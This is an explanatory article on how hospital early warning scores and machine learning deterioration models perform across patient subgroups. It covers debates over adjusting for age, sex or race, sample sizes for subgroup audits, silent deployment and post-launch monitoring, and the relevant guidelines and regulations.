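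Performance also depends on the hospital. The previous version of eCART, which uses a simpler statistical method, had an AUROC of 0.754 in one of the three health systems, well below the 0.808 for NEWS. In another, its AUROC was 0.812, slightly higher than the new version's.

Adding data from more patients is a common suggestion for improving a model's results in small groups. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this on records from American intensive care units. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Adding data from hospitals with more patients from a particular group didn't reliably help that group. The best results came from combining extra data with recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities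 to match how often the event happens.

A model built at Salford Royal Hospital in Greater Manchester from 118,886 emergency admissions was designed with fairness in mind. At the same sensitivity as a NEWS2 score of 5, about 40%, its PPV for death or critical care within 24 hours was 64%, compared with 18% for NEWS2. The version that used only vital signs widened the differences in how often each age group was flagged. The versions that used more data mostly reduced such differences or left them about the same.

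The largest single gain in Salford came from adding staff decisions, such as where they had sent the patient at triage. A model that relies on these decisions partly repeats staff's judgment, so it is less useful as a check on that judgment and could pass on any bias in it.

### Do the models help only high-risk patients?

Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, reported in November that complex models add almost nothing to NEWS across a whole hospital. The report summarizes a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* on about 2.1 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, gives the AUROCs for death within 24 hours:

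| Score | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |
| NEWS | All the usual items | 0.902 |
| DEWS | NEWS-Light with age and sex | 0.908 |
| XGB-EWS | Machine learning on vital signs, age, sex, blood tests and medical history | 0.932 |

The researchers also compared the scores' net benefit. According to Yesil, the machine learning model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0–4 and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

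Despite these figures, a better score may still be worthwhile for low scorers. Very few of them die within a day, so no model could add many correct identifications. In the English hospital that Holland and colleagues studied, about 4 in 10,000 patients with a first score below 3 died within 24 hours. If the Danish rate was similar, 0.9 extra identifications would be around a fifth of these deaths. Low scorers who die are the patients NEWS misses, and any group whose risk it understates will be over-represented among them.

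The same study found that leaving out blood pressure and temperature made almost no difference among patients with a NEWS of 0–4. Yesil suggests hospitals could use simplified scoring for low-risk patients to save nurses' time. But the researchers used the full NEWS to identify those patients, and a nurse who stopped measuring blood pressure wouldn't know when a patient had left the low-risk group.

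### Should a score count age, sex or race?

The main argument for including these characteristics is that if the same vital signs carry different risks in two groups, a score that ignores the group will understate the risk in one and overstate it in the other. Candel and colleagues warn that doctors may then make the wrong decisions about treatment or admission.

The main argument against adjusting the score for each group is that two patients with identical measurements would get different care because of who they are. IEWS gives a man 1 point more than a woman with the same vital signs and age, so he could get an urgent review when she doesn't. Those who favour including sex would reply that his risk is higher, which is reasonable if the difference is large and stable. But in the Dutch data, adding sex to a score that already included age didn't improve discrimination and improved calibration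 only somewhat.

The statistical case for adjusting for age is stronger, but patients at high risk of dying aren't necessarily likely to benefit from an urgent visit. A score that gives every 85-year-old 6 points could fill the night team's list with stable old people. Doctors could also come to see high scores in old patients as normal and respond to them less.

Age can also raise or lower a score, depending on the outcome the researchers chose. IEWS predicts death in hospital and adds points for age. The Salford model predicts death or critical care within 24 hours and lowered the estimated risk for older patients. Patients aged 80 and over had the lowest rate of these events, probably because doctors seldom send very frail patients to critical care. A hospital using that model could give older patients less attention because doctors had offered them less intensive treatment in the past.

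The same problem is more serious for race. If doctors transferred Black patients to intensive care later than White patients who were equally ill, a model trained on transfers would learn that Black patients were at lower risk. Better pulse oximeters would reduce measurement error directly, whereas an extra point for Black patients might offset the average error but would be wrong for many individuals, because skin tone varies widely within any racial group and the error varies between devices.

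American kidney specialists faced a similar choice over an equation that estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same blood result. In 2021 they recommended an equation without race, partly because they were concerned that the old one delayed Black patients' referral for specialist care and transplants.

Removing race from the inputs doesn't guarantee equal results either. A model with dozens of other inputs can reproduce differences between groups through blood tests, previous admissions or how often staff took measurements.

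It may be better to measure what age or race stands in for, such as frailty. *Evaluation of the FI-Lab, a laboratory-based, automated frailty index for acute care* (2026) describes a measure of frailty calculated from 25 common blood tests, with no extra work for staff. It predicted death within a year better than NEWS2 and nearly as well as age did, and its performance was consistent across patient groups. Ward alerts need to cover a much shorter period, so researchers would first have to show that the index improves prediction within 24 hours.

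Staff could also adjust the score for the individual patient. A Danish trial, whose registration is listed by Veeva, was designed to compare the usual early warning score with one that nurses could change after assessing the patient, using the same rules for calling help in both cases. For example, a nurse could take off points if a patient's blood pressure is always low.

### A successor to NEWS2

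The Royal College of Physicians doesn't seem to have announced a date for a new version of the score. The most concrete plan is *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2* (Plummer, Cong and colleagues, 2025), which describes how a Newcastle team would refine the score using its hospital trust's records from December 2018 to June 2024. Possible inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, the percentage of oxygen a patient receives, nurses' concern, and blood pressure both lying and standing. The team expected results by December 2026 and aims to introduce the new score across the NHS by 2029.

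Plummer and colleagues plan to test the new score on data from other trusts, which is necessary because Newcastle's patients don't represent the whole country. They give particular attention to older patients, who they say were left out when NEWS2 was developed.

However, their list of performance measures includes neither calibration nor separate results for each ethnic group. It does include accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, which is not very informative when deterioration is rare. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a score that flags nobody is 98% accurate. A new score could also have a higher AUROC than NEWS2 and still understate the risk in older patients.

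## How should a hospital check subgroup performance before and after deployment?

Before it has any results, a hospital can choose the groups, the outcome, the threshold and the largest performance gap between groups it would tolerate, and work out how many deteriorations it needs for the check. It then runs the score without showing it to anyone on the wards. If the results are acceptable, staff start using the score and the hospital keeps checking it. With NEWS, a hospital usually has to skip the silent run because staff already act on the score.

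### Choosing the groups and the measure

Writing down the subgroups in advance stops an analyst from reporting only the comparisons that came out well. For NEWS, the list should include age bands, sex, ethnicity, frailty, chronic lung disease, and surgical and medical patients, because earlier studies found or suggested differences across these groups.

Checking performance by demographic group alone isn't enough, because it can miss differences between clinical groups. *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025) describes a model with an AUROC of 0.869 in medical patients and 0.677 in surgical patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* tested a model that predicts death within 14 days at seven Toronto-area hospitals. The model did about equally well in men and women, but its AUROC was 0.87 in patients with infections and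 0.77 in those with cancer.

Patients with no recorded ethnicity belong on the list too. Byrd and colleagues found that in the American Midwest, the Epic Deterioration Index did 14% worse on measures of bias for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

The right measure depends on what staff do when the score is high. Roy and colleagues put the share of missed cases first for a score that predicts hospital readmission, because a missed patient goes home without extra nursing visits, while a false alarm takes up some of a coordinator's time. They do the same for sepsis warnings. For NEWS, a hospital should also report each group's missed cases at thresholds of 5 and 7, along with the number of alerts.

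To check calibration, the hospital can compare the number of deteriorations in each group with the number expected if the group had the same risk at each score as all patients. Suppose 0.5% of all patients who score 0–4 deteriorate within 24 hours, 5% of those who score 5–6, and 15% of those who score 7 or more. A group with 1,600, 300 and 100 patients in these bands would be expected to have 8 + 15 + 15 = 38 deteriorations. If 57 occur, the group's risk is 1.5 times the expected risk, with a confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1.9. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a similar check at a Californian health system, which compared predicted with actual unplanned hospital visits by race, gender and neighbourhood.

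### How many deteriorations does a check need?

Sensitivity depends only on patients who deteriorate, so their number sets the precision, however many other patients the hospital has. To pin a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about this many deteriorations in the group:

1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the group must include 246 patients who deteriorate (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025). If 2.4% of patients deteriorate, as among the emergency patients over 80 in Rome, the group must contain about 10,250 patients. The last column of the table shows how many patients the whole hospital must follow if the group makes up 5% of them.

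| Margin around a sensitivity of 80% | Deteriorations in the group | Patients in the group | Patients in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 2,600 | 52,000 |
| 5 points | 246 | 10,250 | 205,000 |
| 3 points | 683 | 28,500 | 569,000 |

Few hospitals have enough events in a small ethnic group to reach the second row. Black patients in the Birmingham study may have had about 29 events, which would make a sensitivity of 46% uncertain by 18 percentage points in either direction.

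Specificity is much easier to estimate than sensitivity. In a group of 10,250 patients, about 10,000 stay well, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 80% to within 1 percentage point. An audit can therefore measure the false alarm rate precisely but give a very imprecise estimate of how many deteriorating patients the score misses.

The formula also assumes that events are independent, but one patient can contribute several events and many similar scores. An analyst should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole patients.

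Hospitals with too few patients in a subgroup can pool their counts without sharing patient records. Each hospital needs to provide only four numbers per subgroup: patients flagged and not flagged, among those who deteriorated and among those who didn't. Pooling suits NEWS better than a model that each hospital adjusts for itself, because NEWS uses the same points and thresholds everywhere. The analyst should still compare subgroups within each hospital before combining the results, since the accuracy of NEWS varied more between American health systems than between racial groups.

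### When "no significant difference" hides a gap

Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, tested a machine learning model in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The model, P-WIN, uses 550 items from the patient's record to predict events such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation (putting in a breathing tube). It ran silently for 90 days in early 2026, with an alert threshold fixed in advance. Of 1,005 patients aged up to 24, 62 had a total of 99 events. P-WIN flagged 73% of the events 1 to 24 hours ahead, while the unit's existing automatic tool caught 39%.

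P-WIN missed 17% of events in White patients and 43% in Black patients (sensitivity 0.83 and 0.57). The P value for the difference was .07, above the usual cut-off of .05, so Tweedy and colleagues reported no significant difference and wrote that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

A P value of .07 means that if the sensitivities were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. It doesn't mean that they are probably equal. The published confidence intervals for sensitivity run from 0.72 to 0.93 for White patients and from 0.33 to 0.81 for Black patients. These imply that the gap could be anywhere from about 0 to 52 percentage points. The best single estimate is 26 points, which would be a serious difference in an intensive care unit.

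The study was too small to answer the question because only 15 Black patients had an event. It would have needed about 45 events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 26 points. Collecting that many might have taken six months instead of three.

Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge that small numbers limited this test, and they call for more monitoring. They also found no racial bias when they tested the model on patients from 2021 and 2022. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model that catches 57% of Black patients' events to an older tool that catches 39% of all patients' events, but it should describe the result as a possible large gap that needs more data.

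To show that a score performs similarly in two groups, a hospital must set in advance the largest gap it would accept, say 10 percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. P-WIN would have failed this test even for sex, because although its sensitivity was 0.72 in male patients and 0.73 in female patients, the true difference could be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

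### Testing many groups, and groups within groups

An audit can also find gaps that don't exist. If a hospital tests 20 groups in which the score works equally well, and counts every P value below .05 as a gap, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Roy and colleagues' audit method compares 15 kinds of group across 16 diseases, and those 240 comparisons would produce about 12 significant results even if there were no real gaps.

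Roy and colleagues correct for comparing many subgroups by limiting the expected share of false findings among the gaps an audit reports. But any such correction makes real gaps harder to detect, and audits are already most likely to miss gaps in small groups. The best compromise is probably to name a few main comparisons in advance and make sure that each has enough events. The hospital can report the rest with their confidence intervals and retest any surprising gaps on later patients.

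The same caution applies to software that searches for subgroups in which a model performs worse. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* presents one such method, AFISP, whose search includes subgroups nobody had thought to name. AFISP found subgroups in which a model that predicts deterioration performed worse. Because the search picks out the worst results, some will be due to chance, and a hospital should confirm them in new data before acting.

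Performance is even harder to check in groups defined by several characteristics at once, because they can contain very few deaths. Al Noman and colleagues split their intensive care patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance together. The model's sensitivity for death was 0.805 among all Black patients, 0.944 among Black women with Medicare (the American public insurance mainly for older people), and 0.400 among Black women in the "Other" insurance category. The last two figures are based on only 18 and 5 deaths. The model identified 2 of the 5 deaths in the "Other" group, so its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.77.

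The results for White patients are more reliable because they are based on 304 deaths. Sensitivity was 0.747 overall and varied only modestly across the four largest subgroups, from 0.683 to 0.782. Half of the 30 combinations had five deaths or fewer, too few for any method to audit properly.

Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, found a similar drop in a different model, which predicts death in intensive care. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of the drop comes from the event rate, because this measure falls when fewer patients die, and 9% of Black patients died compared with 13% overall. The AUROC, which the event rate doesn't affect, was only slightly lower for Black patients (0.86) than overall (0.89).

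### Running the score silently

In a silent run, the computer calculates the score for real patients in real time, but staff don't see it. Because alerts can't change the outcomes, the hospital avoids one of the biggest distortions in the records. A silent run can also reveal technical faults. During P-WIN's 90-day silent run, requests for patient data sometimes failed, and Tweedy and colleagues want to fix this before any clinician relies on the model.

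A hospital can run a new model silently while staff keep using NEWS. The comparison will still slightly favour a new score that flags different patients, because when staff prevent a deterioration after a NEWS alert, that alert counts as a false alarm.

If the new score is better than the old one, every extra month of silent testing leaves patients with the worse one. A hospital could set an end date, switch the score on if its performance in the main groups looks acceptable, and publish a list of the groups that still have too few events to judge.

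Some hospitals can't run a new model silently before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four American health systems that replaced the first version of Epic's sepsis model with the second. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so the new version sent the alerts while the old one ran in the background.

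### Three audits of scores in use

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

Wong and colleagues reported the sepsis rate, typical score and AUROC for each group by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance followed the sepsis rate closely, and they found no major departures from this pattern that suggested bias. But they didn't report the share of cases missed in each group at the alert threshold, although they had the data to do so. At Emory, in Atlanta, 1,074 Black patients had sepsis, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 3 percentage points. Each system had only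 30 to 68 cases among Asian patients.

Alerts were also likely to be correct more often for some groups than for others. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.3% of Black patients' visits and 2.3% of White patients' visits involved sepsis. If sensitivity were 60% and specificity 96% in both groups, about 16% of alerts for Black patients and 26% of alerts for White patients would be correct.

The audit left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was ready. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system. If staff took blood later from one group than from another, the audit would have dropped more of that group's cases. It also counted sepsis only in patients who received antibiotics and a culture test, so it can't show whether doctors missed more cases in some groups.

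In Toronto, Colacci and colleagues (2025) also examined what staff did after alerts in their audit of CHARTwatch, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care on general medical wards. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that the risk of unexpected death fell by 26% with the tool. The audit compared a period before the launch with late 2020 to mid-2022, weighting the patients to make the two periods comparable. It grouped patients by age, sex, homelessness, and the wealth and racial or immigrant make-up of their neighbourhood.

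Sensitivity was broadly similar across the groups. Specificity was lower in the oldest patients, so staff answered more false alarms for them. Deaths did not change significantly in any group, but the groups were small and, as with P-WIN, this doesn't show that everyone benefited equally. The hospital had no reliable record of race, and neighbourhood is a poor substitute for it, since a Black patient may live in a mostly White area.

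The most striking change was in homeless patients. Doctors recorded new resuscitation instructions for 2.7% of them before the launch and 27.5% afterwards, with no significant change in other patients. The alerts came with a set procedure that included discussing the patient's wishes, so the rise may mean that doctors had conversations they used to skip. It could also mean that they became quicker to limit treatment for homeless people. An audit of the score's accuracy alone would have missed this change, and only someone reading the notes could tell which explanation is right.

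Unlike NEWS, Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors use it to decide whom to help early. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, checked it in about 4.3 million people, using a single date in 2016. The score was generally well calibrated, but its error rates differed widely between demographic groups.

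The false negative rate here is the share of people below a cut-off who then had an emergency admission. It measures the risk in unflagged people, not the share of admissions that the score missed. It was higher in people over 65 than in those under 25, and higher in towns than in the countryside. False positives, as a share of people flagged, were more common among the young, the least deprived and people living on islands. Most of these gaps remained after adjusting for age, sex and deprivation.

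Thoma and colleagues argue against changing the score to remove the gaps between groups. They say that doctors who want to find the people most likely to need admission should choose those with the highest scores, whatever their group, and that forcing the error rates to match would make the score less accurate overall. This argument is convincing for a calibrated score that ranks people for planned help, but less so for NEWS, which isn't calibrated across age groups. It also doesn't address what a hospital should do about an alert that misses more emergencies in one group.

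In the audit, accidents and other external causes were over-represented among people who had a score below 10% but were then admitted or died, especially in men, people under 25 and the most deprived areas. Most of these events could not have been predicted from any health record, so any score will appear to perform poorly in a group with many accidents.

The results by ethnicity are the least reliable. The records had no ethnicity for 11% of people and classed a quarter of the rest as non-white. The 2022 census put the non-white share of Scotland's population at about 7%, so either the records or the grouping is wrong.

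### Keeping watch after the launch

A score's performance can drift after it passes its first check, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. If a small group has only ten deteriorations a month, a hospital needs two years to collect 246, so repeating the full audit every few months would mostly measure chance. One alternative is a running total called a CUSUM chart. Each month staff add the amount by which the gap between groups exceeds its expected size, and they investigate when the total passes a set limit. Random changes tend to cancel out, so the total can reveal a small but lasting change.

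Roy and colleagues tested this as the last of five stages in their audit method, KAISEN. The first four divide patients into groups, measure the gaps, look for the cause, and try to correct it. They measured each gap as the larger of two differences between groups, in the share of events caught and in the share of well patients flagged. All their patients were synthetic, so they knew the true answer and could see where each stage broke down:

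- Whether a gap reached statistical significance depended less on its size alone than on its size compared with the smallest gap the data could detect.
- Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating the probabilities for each group narrowed it in only 19, although this method was better at making the probabilities accurate.
- The stage that looks for a cause was right in all 144 cases when it had the correct information about which variables stood in for a patient's background. With the wrong variables it identified none of 48 cases, and it gave no warning that it had failed.
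- The CUSUM alarms depended heavily on the particular set of patients. A limit that worked for one set gave false alarms or missed real changes in another.

Hospitals can't adopt the numbers, since they come from simulated data, but the third finding matters to anyone buying auditing software. A report of no bias could mean that there is none, that the software examined the wrong variables, or that the group was too small to show it. The hospital should ask how large a gap the audit could have detected. The fourth finding suggests that each hospital should set its own alarm limit using a period of its own data.

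Monitoring the data that go into the score also helps, because changes in them appear sooner than changes in outcomes. For NEWS, staff could track, for each group, the share of patients with complete measurements, the time between repeat measurements, and the number of patients on the second oxygen scale without a confirming blood test.

### What guidelines and regulators require

The main reporting checklist for studies of prediction models that use regression or machine learning is TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024. Under it, researchers should report a model's performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups and describe any steps they took to make the model fair. Reviewers use a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, to judge the quality of such studies and their risk of bias, but neither is binding on hospitals.

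The TRIPOD+AI checklist also lets researchers choose the measure and the sample size. The P-WIN study and the Epic study both followed it, but the P-WIN study called a 26-point gap fair, and the Epic study gave no error rates by group at the threshold.

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should consider important subgroups when they test a device and tell users how it performs in them. When Byrd and colleagues tested the Epic Deterioration Index in 2023, hundreds of hospitals had adopted it, but Epic did not report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. A US rule then required makers of certified record systems to tell hospitals, starting in 2025, how they had tested predictive tools for fairness. At the end of that year, the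 government proposed dropping the requirement.

Another American rule, issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals themselves. It prohibits them from discriminating through decision tools, automated or not, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This second duty doesn't apply to NEWS, which uses none of these inputs, even though NEWS understates older patients' risk because it leaves out age. The duty would apply to a version that added points for age and sex.

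Roller and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups. They compare this to the leaflet in a box of medicine, and warn that disclosing a performance gap shouldn't become an excuse for not fixing it. The requirement was never due to apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act doesn't cover a chart that adds up points.

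Simple scores have rarely been checked in this way. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined four readmission risk scores that had been widely used for more than a decade with little or no testing for bias. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* reviewed 690 clinical tools from a popular medical calculator website and found that men were over-represented among the patients used to develop them.

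England requires hospitals to use NEWS2, but no British rule seems to require them to report its accuracy by age or ethnic group. The closest requirement is in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different ages, sexes and races. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. No court seems to have applied the same reasoning to a clinical score, but the duty covers everything an NHS hospital does, including scoring patients on paper charts.
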